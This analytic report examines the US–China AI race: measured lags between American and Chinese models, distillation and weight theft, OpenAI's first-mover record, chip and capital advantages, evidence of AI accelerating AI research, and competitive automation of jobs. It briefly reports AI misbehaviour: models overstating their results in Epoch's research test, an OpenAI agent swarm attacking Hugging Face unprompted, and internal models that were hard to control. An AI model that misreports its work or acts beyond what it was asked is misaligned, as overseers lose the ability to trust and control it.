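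The American government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, arrived at a longer lag. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. It borrowed its method from school examinations. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and the model solves the task with probability

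p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting them to the results, then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

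Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, its model was about as good as two-month-old American models. Some of CAISI's results show why that comparison was misleading.

| Percentage of tasks solved | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| University mathematics contest for schools (public) | 96 | 96 |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 96 | 90 |
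| Fixing faults in software (public) | 81 | 74 |
| Moving software to another language (not public) | 78 | 44 |
| Abstract puzzles (not public) | 79 | 46 |

A developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found the same pattern, with open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The longer figures are probably a better guide to how a model will do on work it hasn't seen. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the race, but it fixed its tests before seeing the results, which left it less room to favour American models.

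The lag also varies by subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months for cyberattack and defence skills. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, had found in July that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was well below the frontier at these tasks.

### Headlines on release day

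A follower closes the gap in jumps, so its position looks best on the day it releases a model. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used index when it launched in July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) noted that the model had fallen to ninth by mid-September.

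It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the lag shrank from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months by July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Epoch AI found a slight increase, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

Extrapolating is riskier still. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate by Mozilla, a non-profit that campaigns for open models, that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months, based on how long a task each could complete. Mozilla calculated that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates had continued, open-weight models would have caught up in about 11 months.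 Ten weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and suggested that the lag could grow to nine months. The index had meanwhile added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so the change in scores exaggerates how much the models' relative performance changed.

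### The models nobody can test

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can use. A race to AGI depends on what each developer has in its own laboratory, and the leader may hold its best model back for longer than the follower does. Suppose the leader releases a model five months after finishing it, and the follower releases its own one month after finishing it. If the follower's release comes three months after the leader's, the true lead is seven months.

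The leading companies hold models back. A November 2026 Axios story, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Such a lead earns nothing from customers while the model stays private, but the company can use the model in its own research, and rivals can't copy a model they can't use.

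### How a lead leaks

Companies have given away some of the most important advances in AI. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson (2026) note that Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Employees also take ideas with them when they leave. Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked at OpenAI.

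Even a release that explains little can help rivals, as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did in September 2024. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson think that the American lead rested mainly on chips, data and money before o1, and that o1 made it depend more on algorithms, where Chinese researchers were better able to compete.

Anthropic has described distillation campaigns by three Chinese developers that involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so a single account might have looked like an ordinary busy customer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Several Chinese companies deny relying on distillation.

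The committee's conclusion may be too strong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judges that distillation explains some of that model's performance but nowhere near all of it. Kimi K3 was also the largest open-weight model anyone had released, and larger models usually do better. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model is worse at hacking than one would expect from its general scores. One possible reason is that American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a developer distilling their models gets fewer answers to train on.

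Followers save a great deal of computation, whatever their mix of copying and invention. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, so Moonshot nearly matched OpenAI's result less than six months later with about one eleventh of the computation. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Kimi may do less well on private tests. Even so, the saving appears much larger than Korinek's figures for better algorithms and chips would predict over half a year.

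Leaders can slow some of these leaks by looking for suspicious accounts, and many now hide the steps of a model's reasoning, which are especially useful for training a copy. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and DeepSeek is reportedly finding the technique harder to use. Keeping a model off the market would work better, but leaders would lose the income from selling it.

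### Theft and sabotage

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a rival government could get the leader's full model by stealing its weights. They cite a five-level security scale, where level 5 means being able to withstand the best-resourced states. Experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and a few months of hurried improvements would be very unlikely to get them to level 4 or 5. A race also discourages companies from taking the time to protect themselves properly.

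The two philosophers use this to question whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. They reason that if AI improves in steps, being one step ahead may not be enough. A country with level-30 AI might be able to dominate one with level-15 AI, but not one with level-29 AI. The leader would have to get many steps ahead while its rivals were trying to steal its work. At current leads, it would have only a few months to do so.

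Theft has limits, though. The thief needs chips, and people who can run the model and improve it. Mozilla's recommended configuration for Kimi K3, whose weights are free, calls for at least 64 specialised processors, so most people who download the model can't run it. A stolen model also falls behind as the leader keeps improving its own. A country that stole the leader's newest model once a year, and made no progress of its own in between, would be six months behind on average.

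A rival that cannot catch up could still stop the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states that fear subjugation to consider sabotage or even missile strikes, either of which could halt work at a data centre almost immediately. On this argument, a lead is most at risk when it is about to become decisive, because rivals then have the strongest reason to attack. As with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the threat works only if rivals can see what the leader is doing, so it restrains a company that keeps its best models secret less than one that announces each advance.

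### OpenAI after ChatGPT

OpenAI is the obvious commercial test case for first-mover advantage in AI. It launched ChatGPT, the first mass-market chatbot, on 30 November 2022, and for a long time afterwards no rival had nearly as many users.

Much of that advantage has lasted among consumers. The web analytics company Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT received about 87 percent of visits to AI chatbot sites in January 2025 and about 65 percent a year later, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from about 6 percent to more than 20 percent. Google started late but could offer Gemini to people who already used its search engine and phones. An established advantage of this kind lets a large follower overtake a pioneer.

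Business customers left OpenAI faster than consumers did. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that OpenAI's share of companies' spending on language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025. Anthropic's share rose from 12 to 40 percent, and Google's from 7 to 21 percent. A firm that pays for millions of requests has more to gain from comparing suppliers than someone who asks a chatbot for recipes, and its programmers can often switch to another model without much work.

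Anthropic's revenue then caught up with OpenAI's. In spring 2026 OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, while Anthropic reported an annual rate above $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The two companies count sales through cloud providers differently, so it isn't certain which was ahead. In December Fortune reported that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating.

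Investors also changed their minds. In autumn 2025 they valued OpenAI at $500 billion and Anthropic at $183 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $852 billion in March 2026. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, the company ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

Being first helped OpenAI become one of the most valuable private companies in the world. It didn't stay ahead in every market, and it lost ground soonest where customers compared products most carefully. This fits reasonably well with Suarez and Lanzolla's theory, which predicts a brief advantage when technology and market are both growing fast, although four years is too short a time to know whether the consumer lead will last. ChatGPT was also only a better product, so we can infer little from it about a system that could help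 its owner build the next one.

### Do customers need the best model?

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, thinks winner-take-most competition is less likely in AI than it was on the internet, where network effects were powerful. In a September 2026 interview with the Harvard Gazette, *Who'll win AI race?*, he says that people lose nothing by using different chatbots and that switching has so far been fairly easy. Arbel and Tokson also find few network effects, and note that users care about price, speed and reliability as well as intelligence.

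Furman compares frontier models to cars that can go 300, then 400, then 500 miles an hour, when only racing drivers need the fastest one. If most work needs only a model that is good enough, companies at the frontier will compete for a shrinking group of customers while everyone else buys something cheaper. Furman thinks that how people use AI in their jobs will matter much more to the economy as a whole than which country reached the frontier first. This is close to Ding's view of earlier technologies.

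Customers' spending only partly supports the comparison. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can switch between hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight. But closed models took 96 percent of the revenue there between May and September 2025. Open-weight models may have gained a larger share of revenue since then. If closed models still earn most of it, a lead of a few months could bring in most of the industry's income even with a minority of the usage.

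Sellers of closed models may also gain a technical advantage from their customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed developers could train their models continuously on user feedback, which developers don't see when people download and run a model themselves. Revenue also pays for the next round of investment, and customers could find it harder to switch once they have built AI into their daily work.

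Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where a model's value depends on how it compares with the opponent's. An army with the second-best system may lose. Two governments could therefore accept his view of ordinary business and still believe that the prize gap between them is large. The measured lag is also longer than average in at least one of these areas, hacking.

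### Chips, capital and power

Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. These leads last because they depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skill that engineers can't learn from a published paper. The hardware that runs AI is protected in the same way, so they think a durable American lead would have to come from chips, data centres and power stations.

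America's lead in hardware is much wider than its lead in models. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more electricity for the same work. Comparing two sites doesn't show the ratio between the two countries, but it does show how hard it is for a Chinese developer to assemble a very large amount of computing capacity in one place.

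Yet a developer with a small fraction of the hardware has been only three to eight months behind, probably because matching an old result takes much less computation than producing it first. But American restrictions have begun to hurt. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, had delayed releases after losing access to advanced chips it had been renting elsewhere in Asia. DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on Huawei's chips.

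Hardware could matter more after AGI than it does now. Today a customer mostly wants a good answer. With AGI, what a country could achieve would depend on how many copies it could run, since each copy would do the work of one or more people. If a follower obtained an exact copy of the leader's system but had 7 percent of the leader's computing capacity, it would have seven AI workers for every 100 in the leading country. The leader would no longer be ahead in knowledge, but it would keep most of its economic lead until the follower could make or buy enough chips.

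Money reinforces this advantage. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of up to $740 billion for the year, which is more than 2 percent of American GDP. In RAND's growth model, the lowest level of extra investment at which a lead grew through investment alone was about 3.6 percent of GDP a year. Current spending is no longer tiny compared with that threshold, though the comparison is loose because these companies also build abroad and buy things other than AI hardware, and RAND counts only the extra investment the leader makes because it is richer.

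The same spending carries a risk for the companies that are ahead. Furman warns that much of the financing assumes they will profit from AI. If rivals force prices down, the leaders could be left with enormous debts and data centres full of ageing chips. A power supply keeps its value for longer. China may have the advantage there because it has been adding generating capacity much faster than the United States.

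### Has progress begun to feed on itself?

An intelligence explosion could still make today's leads a poor guide to later ones. The evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research is mixed.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computation and investment.

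Faster coding may do little to speed up research as a whole. If programming took up 40 percent of a hypothetical research project and AI made it ten times as fast, the project would still take 64 percent of the original time, so research would go only about 1.6 times as fast. Most of the remaining time would go to choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether models can invent new training methods, a part of research that is harder to automate. Two models had to match a recent human method they hadn't seen, and could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the human method, so their results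 are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it. The test covered one problem and publicly available models, so it doesn't show what the companies' strongest internal models can do.

The best evidence of acceleration comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published a record of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The evaluation organisation METR calculated from these data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. Researchers would normally expect a slowdown, since each further reduction in loss tends to require a larger increase in computation than the last.

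METR's calculation shows that something changed at OpenAI, but not that AI caused the change. New ideas from human researchers, better data or a larger budget could also speed up progress. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the improvement may not carry over equally to other subjects. It also wrote in its post that an AI-driven avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

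A week later, in an interview reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. This is hard to reconcile with the October report. He may have had newer models in mind, or he may have counted any useful help as a major factor, whereas the report looked for a change in the overall rate of progress. He also has reasons to sound optimistic, since his company competes for customers and staff. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements and was less flattering to the company.

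Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead even if it began. Returns to research usually diminish, and they expect competitors to catch up once their own systems start improving themselves. That expectation is hasty, because a few months could be an enormous gap during an intelligence explosion, as Kokotajlo argued. Whether competitors catch up depends on whether the leader's progress has slowed by the time their systems start self-improving. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more cautious and leave open how fast the gains from self-improvement would diminish.

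In RAND's growth model, faster research widens a lead only if the leader benefits more than its rivals. The gap between public and internal models is therefore better evidence of a compounding lead than the amount of code AI writes, because rivals in Beijing can also use AI to write code.

### The same lag at a faster pace

A single model's lead disappears quickly, but closed American models have stayed ahead as a group since 2023. Epoch AI's average estimate of how far open-weight models trail them has moved only from three months to four, which suggests that the lead is neither fading nor compounding. Followers probably keep copying the leaders, who pull ahead again by adding chips, researchers and money. If so, a leader that stopped for half a year would lose most of its advantage, which helps explain why its government might worry about anything that slowed it down.

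A constant lag in time can hide a growing difference in ability, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. When Kimi K3 came out, Mowshowitz said the gap was fewer months than before but "the months are denser now". In early 2026, a four-month lag equaled about eight points on Epoch AI's index, or two points a month. If progress became twice as fast and followers stayed four months behind, they would trail by about 16 points.

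The widening lag that Tom's Hardware described in November 2026 may be the start of a compounding lead, but tighter limits on chips and distillation or a pause between Moonshot's releases would have the same effect. If restrictions are responsible, the lag should level off once Chinese companies have adapted to their own chips, but a compounding lead would keep growing even then.

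## What leaders, experts and the public believe about being first

Leads in AI have so far lasted months, but governments and companies act on the advantage they expect from being first, even if it doesn't exist. Mistaken beliefs also shaped the race to build the atomic bomb. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that they had worked with too little caution, largely because the project had misjudged German and Soviet progress. The project also accepted a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere.

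Beliefs are hard to observe. A leader's public statement shows which argument the leader expects to persuade an audience, but the leader may not believe it. Simulation games let researchers watch people make choices, but the stakes aren't real and the designers set the rules. Surveys can measure how common a belief is if they include a question about it.

### What winning means in Washington

The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*). In the plan's introduction, the administration measures victory by the size of a country's AI ecosystem, arguing that the country with the largest will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. By that measure, a country could reach AGI second and still win if more of the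 world used its chips and models.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had a different goal, acquiring AGI, and in 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to achieve it. The journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence behind the proposal threadbare in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which doesn't specify what counts as winning AI or how that would lead to a wider victory.

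How a government defines winning the AI race affects its policy. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates military victory from economic victory. A government preparing for a war fought with AI will keep its best systems away from neutral countries, which might leak them to the enemy, while a government that wants the largest ecosystem should sell to them.

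Company leaders also see a political benefit in being first. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it. It attributes the democracies' advantage mainly to computing power and concedes that Chinese models are not far behind. In this account, a lead in chips brings influence over the rules, which is much weaker than world domination.

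### How much could America afford to slow down?

Amodei (2026) has also made the best-known case for slowing down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that he changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

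Amodei's plan would let companies in democracies slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as writing that if China led, its projects would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct".

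Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research, but estimates of the lead in publicly available models run from about three to eight months. Unless the companies' private lead is much longer, they would use it up before they had the time he wants. He would therefore also lengthen the lead by restricting sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, improving protection against model theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. To Beijing, these measures look like part of the race. The state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

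Bauschard, who agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, thinks Amodei's argument skips too many steps. A country can lead in benchmark scores, cyberattack, robotics, manufacturing or adoption, and different countries may lead in each. Better models don't produce drones without minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers. A lead matters when it gives one side a specific advantage in capability that the other can't counter and that lasts beyond the next model release. He also finds it inconsistent that Amodei fears advanced AI may escape human control, yet assumes it would obey the Chinese government well enough to win a war.

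Another critique, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, objects that Amodei treats autocracy as a threat in itself. It argues that other countries should care whether a state is aggressive, and that a repressive government may mainly endanger its own citizens. This is a fair objection to using the word "authoritarian" as an argument, but it doesn't address how aggressive a government would become once it had an overwhelming advantage.

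Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want Amodei to set the pace. Anthropic was winning the commercial race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a limit that slowed every company equally would help preserve its position. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to slowing down and backs Trump's view that the winner of AI wins. Trump rejected the slowdown plan, but Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run three of Anthropic's main competitors, supported it. The companies may simply have found it easy to endorse a plan that depended on governments.

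### What China's government and companies want

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They see AI as a general-purpose technology that can improve manufacturing, health care, education and government services (Chan, 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). They are competing to make models cheaper to run, get people to adopt them, build AI into robots and vehicles, and produce their own chips. Winning would give China a more productive economy that foreign governments can't cut off from its suppliers. In Chan's account, the gains would come from diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, much as in Jeffrey Ding's account of earlier great powers.

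Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba as exceptions among Chinese company leaders because they talk about AGI. Their companies have much less money to spend on it than their American rivals. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

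Specialists disagree about how far the government shares this ambition. The Wire China reported that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that its top leaders had not made AGI a national priority. By contrast, the Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, argued that Beijing pursues frontier breakthroughs and widespread adoption together because each helps the other. It traced the pursuit of AGI from local programmes that began in 2020 to the "AI+" plan that China's cabinet issued in August 2025. Chan cites the same plan as evidence that Beijing's priority is adoption.

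Official documents can't settle whether Chinese leaders doubt that AGI is near or want it but can't get enough chips, because they might emphasise cheap models and factory robots in either case. An essay in American Affairs treats Beijing's desire to lead the world in AI as beyond dispute and warns American readers against assuming that China has merely settled for second best.

China's behaviour is somewhat better evidence. Rendall and his co-authors see nothing in China like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A government that expected the first AGI to give its owner a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to stop its companies from publishing their best models. But a follower loses less by publishing than a leader does, so China's openness is only weak evidence that it isn't racing.

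China's programme most resembles a race in semiconductors, where Chan describes an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He attributes its urgency largely to American export controls. Washington adopted the controls partly because it feared a race, and they have given Beijing a reason to speed up. Belief in a race can therefore help to create one. The controls may still have been justified, since they also slowed Chinese developers.

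### Who promoted the story of a race

In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues studied how American technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China. One of the four summarised their findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Their account begins in 2017, when China announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. The hearing followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook users' personal data.

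Military suppliers used the same argument to ask for more spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In January 2025 Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI has invoked the race to oppose rules on its use of copyrighted material. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that combining economic and security goals in this way brings American AI companies government patronage.

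Transformer reports that under President Biden, officials came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. Several of the people who shaped the export controls came from research institutes rather than AI companies, and one had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He then started a fund that invested in energy companies, chips and data centres, and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

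The research is good evidence that companies used the story and often gained from it. It can't show that they disbelieved the story, because people tend to believe what is profitable for them. Transformer grants that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that some are sincere while others may be inflating the threat. Aschenbrenner's fund doesn't settle whether he is sincere, since someone who expected a race would also invest in chips. Transformer's own main funder financed two of the institutes that Transformer credits with influencing Biden's policy.

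Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Even if he is right, the motives of those actors don't determine whether the story is true. Chinese companies are only months behind American ones, and one of them could take the lead without any order from Beijing. This supports the claim that American developers have capable Chinese competitors. The claims that China's government is racing to AGI, and that whoever gets there first will dominate, need separate evidence.

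American policy suggests that belief in the race is uneven. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, such as by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the first to AGI would rule the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips to build it. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may nevertheless feel compelled to race if belief in the race spreads.

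### Forty-three rehearsals of the race

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the race to "radically transformative AI", which is roughly equivalent to AGI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 and reported on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Most games had 8 to 12 players, in teams representing the American and Chinese governments and two or more technology companies. Each turn, every team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among projects without knowing the other teams' choices, and it could keep its own choices secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, sometimes by rolling dice.

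The players included students and people who worked at AI companies, think tanks and insurers. In at least 39 games, some players worked on AI or its governance, or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI catastrophes. Of the 35 games played in person or tied to a single country, 21 were in Britain, seven were in the United States and none was in China. The facilitators noticed that players, most of them American or European, were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones.

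In the games, companies nearly always raced once research was public. They told governments how important safety was but often neglected it themselves. The facilitator almost always offered teams the chance to delay releasing their final system because of safety concerns, and no team ever did. Governments mostly reacted to problems after they appeared. Several teams often reached the goal on the same final turn, so there was seldom a single winner. When one side looked likely to win, the other often used cyberattacks or military force to stop it. In about a third of the more recent games, computing power was the main reason for Chinese action against Taiwan.

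According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the runner-up launched these attacks because it had no treaty protecting its independence and saw the leader's AI as a threat to its existence. They now consider such a guarantee critical when only one side will have the most powerful system. They have also become more accepting of a Chinese victory, if Western countries could keep their autonomy. A guarantee reduces what the runner-up loses by coming second, but only if the runner-up trusts the winner to keep its word.

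The rules produced some of these results. States score by accumulating military, cyber and diplomatic power, so players who build up their forces are partly doing what the scoring rewards. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also put transformative AI at the top of the technology tree, and a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe. Knowing which turn is the last probably encourages betrayal too, because nobody can retaliate afterwards.

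The evidence is also limited because only 17 of the 43 games have standard written records. The three facilitators, who had helped design the game, reconstructed its patterns partly from memory, and they describe events as "common" or "typical" without counting most of them. Katzke and Futerman cite the game as evidence that a state losing the race might attack. It supports their account of the motive but gives little indication of how likely an attack is. The refusal to delay is more informative, because the rules allowed a delay and many players knew the dangers. But a player who ignores a risk to see how the game ends may be more careful with a real one.

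### What experts and employees say, and what to ask the public

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the respondents thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Such an acceleration would make a lead of a few months more valuable, but the finding doesn't show whether the first mover would keep the benefits. Many researchers now expect AGI sooner than they did in 2023.

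In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if it ever became necessary. That wording could attract both people who want a slowdown now and people who only want the option. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, went further and said that "we must coordinate to slow down", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

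The statement shows that many employees would like a way to slow the race together, but it is a petition, not a survey, so it can't show what share of employees agree. One would expect this wish if they thought slowing down alone would only give someone else the lead.

The public's views can't be inferred from those of the researchers or employees, and people's answers are likely to depend on what a question assumes, such as whether China would also slow down. The same person might say that AI is developing too fast, that the United States should not slow down while China continues, and that both countries should slow down if each could check on the other. These answers are consistent, but a pollster could count that person as an opponent of the race by asking only the first question, or as a supporter by asking only the second.

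A poll about economic disruption would also have to tell people what they would give up. Asking only whether the government should protect workers from AI, or whether America should beat China, doesn't reveal whether people would still want that protection if China might gain six months as a result, or whether they would give up their own jobs to beat China.

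## How competition affects firms' decisions to replace workers

Most of the job cuts would come from ordinary employers, which compete with one another and not with the companies trying to build AGI. If this competition makes them replace more workers than they otherwise would, an agreement between the United States and China to slow AGI development would not stop them.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competing firms can automate so much that their own profits suffer, even if they all foresee this. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its workers with AI reduces sales at every firm those workers used to buy from.

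### One firm's saving, everyone's lost customers

In a hypothetical market, ten firms sell similar products, and each employs a group of workers who earn 100 in total. AI can do one group's work for 70, so a firm that replaces its group saves 30. The replaced workers had spent half their wages on the firms' products and find no other income, so the ten firms together lose 50 in sales, or 5 each.

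The firm that automates gains 30 and loses 5, which leaves it 25 better off. The other nine lose 45 between them, so the ten firms together are 20 worse off. The table shows the results as more firms automate.

| Number of firms that automate | Change in profit for each firm that automates | Change in profit for each firm that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +25 | −5 |
| 5 | +5 | −25 |
| 9 | −15 | −45 |
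| 10 | −20 | (none left) |

A firm is 25 better off automating than keeping its workers, whatever the other firms do. For instance, if the other nine have already automated, it loses 20 by joining them and 45 by keeping its workers. All ten therefore automate, and each ends up 20 worse off than before. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in RAND's model of two countries. The first firm to automate has a first-mover advantage, but it disappears as others copy the move. Once seven firms have automated, the first one earns less than it did at the start.

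More competitors make the problem worse, because each firm bears less of the damage it causes. A monopolist would lose the full 50 to save 30, so it would keep its workers. With two firms, each would bear 25 of the loss, which is less than the 30 it would save. With a hundred, each would bear 0.5 and could almost ignore it.

In the full model, each firm chooses what share of its tasks to automate, and each further task is harder to hand over to AI than the last. Let s be the saving per task, N the number of firms, k the rate at which the difficulty rises, and ℓ the sales that all the firms together lose per automated task. Each firm automates a share of its tasks equal to

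(s − ℓ/N)/k

but the share that would maximise the firms' combined profit is

(s − ℓ)/k

The difference is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which grows with the number of firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which AI costs 30 percent of a worker's wage, workers spend half of their income in the market, and new jobs or benefits replace 30 percent of lost wages. Replacing a worker then saves 0.7 of a wage and reduces sales by 0.35 of a wage. With many competitors, firms automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly. If k equals one wage, they automate 70 percent of tasks instead of 35 percent. At 70 percent, the lost sales and the cost of automating the hardest tasks cancel the saving, so the firms earn exactly what they did before automating.

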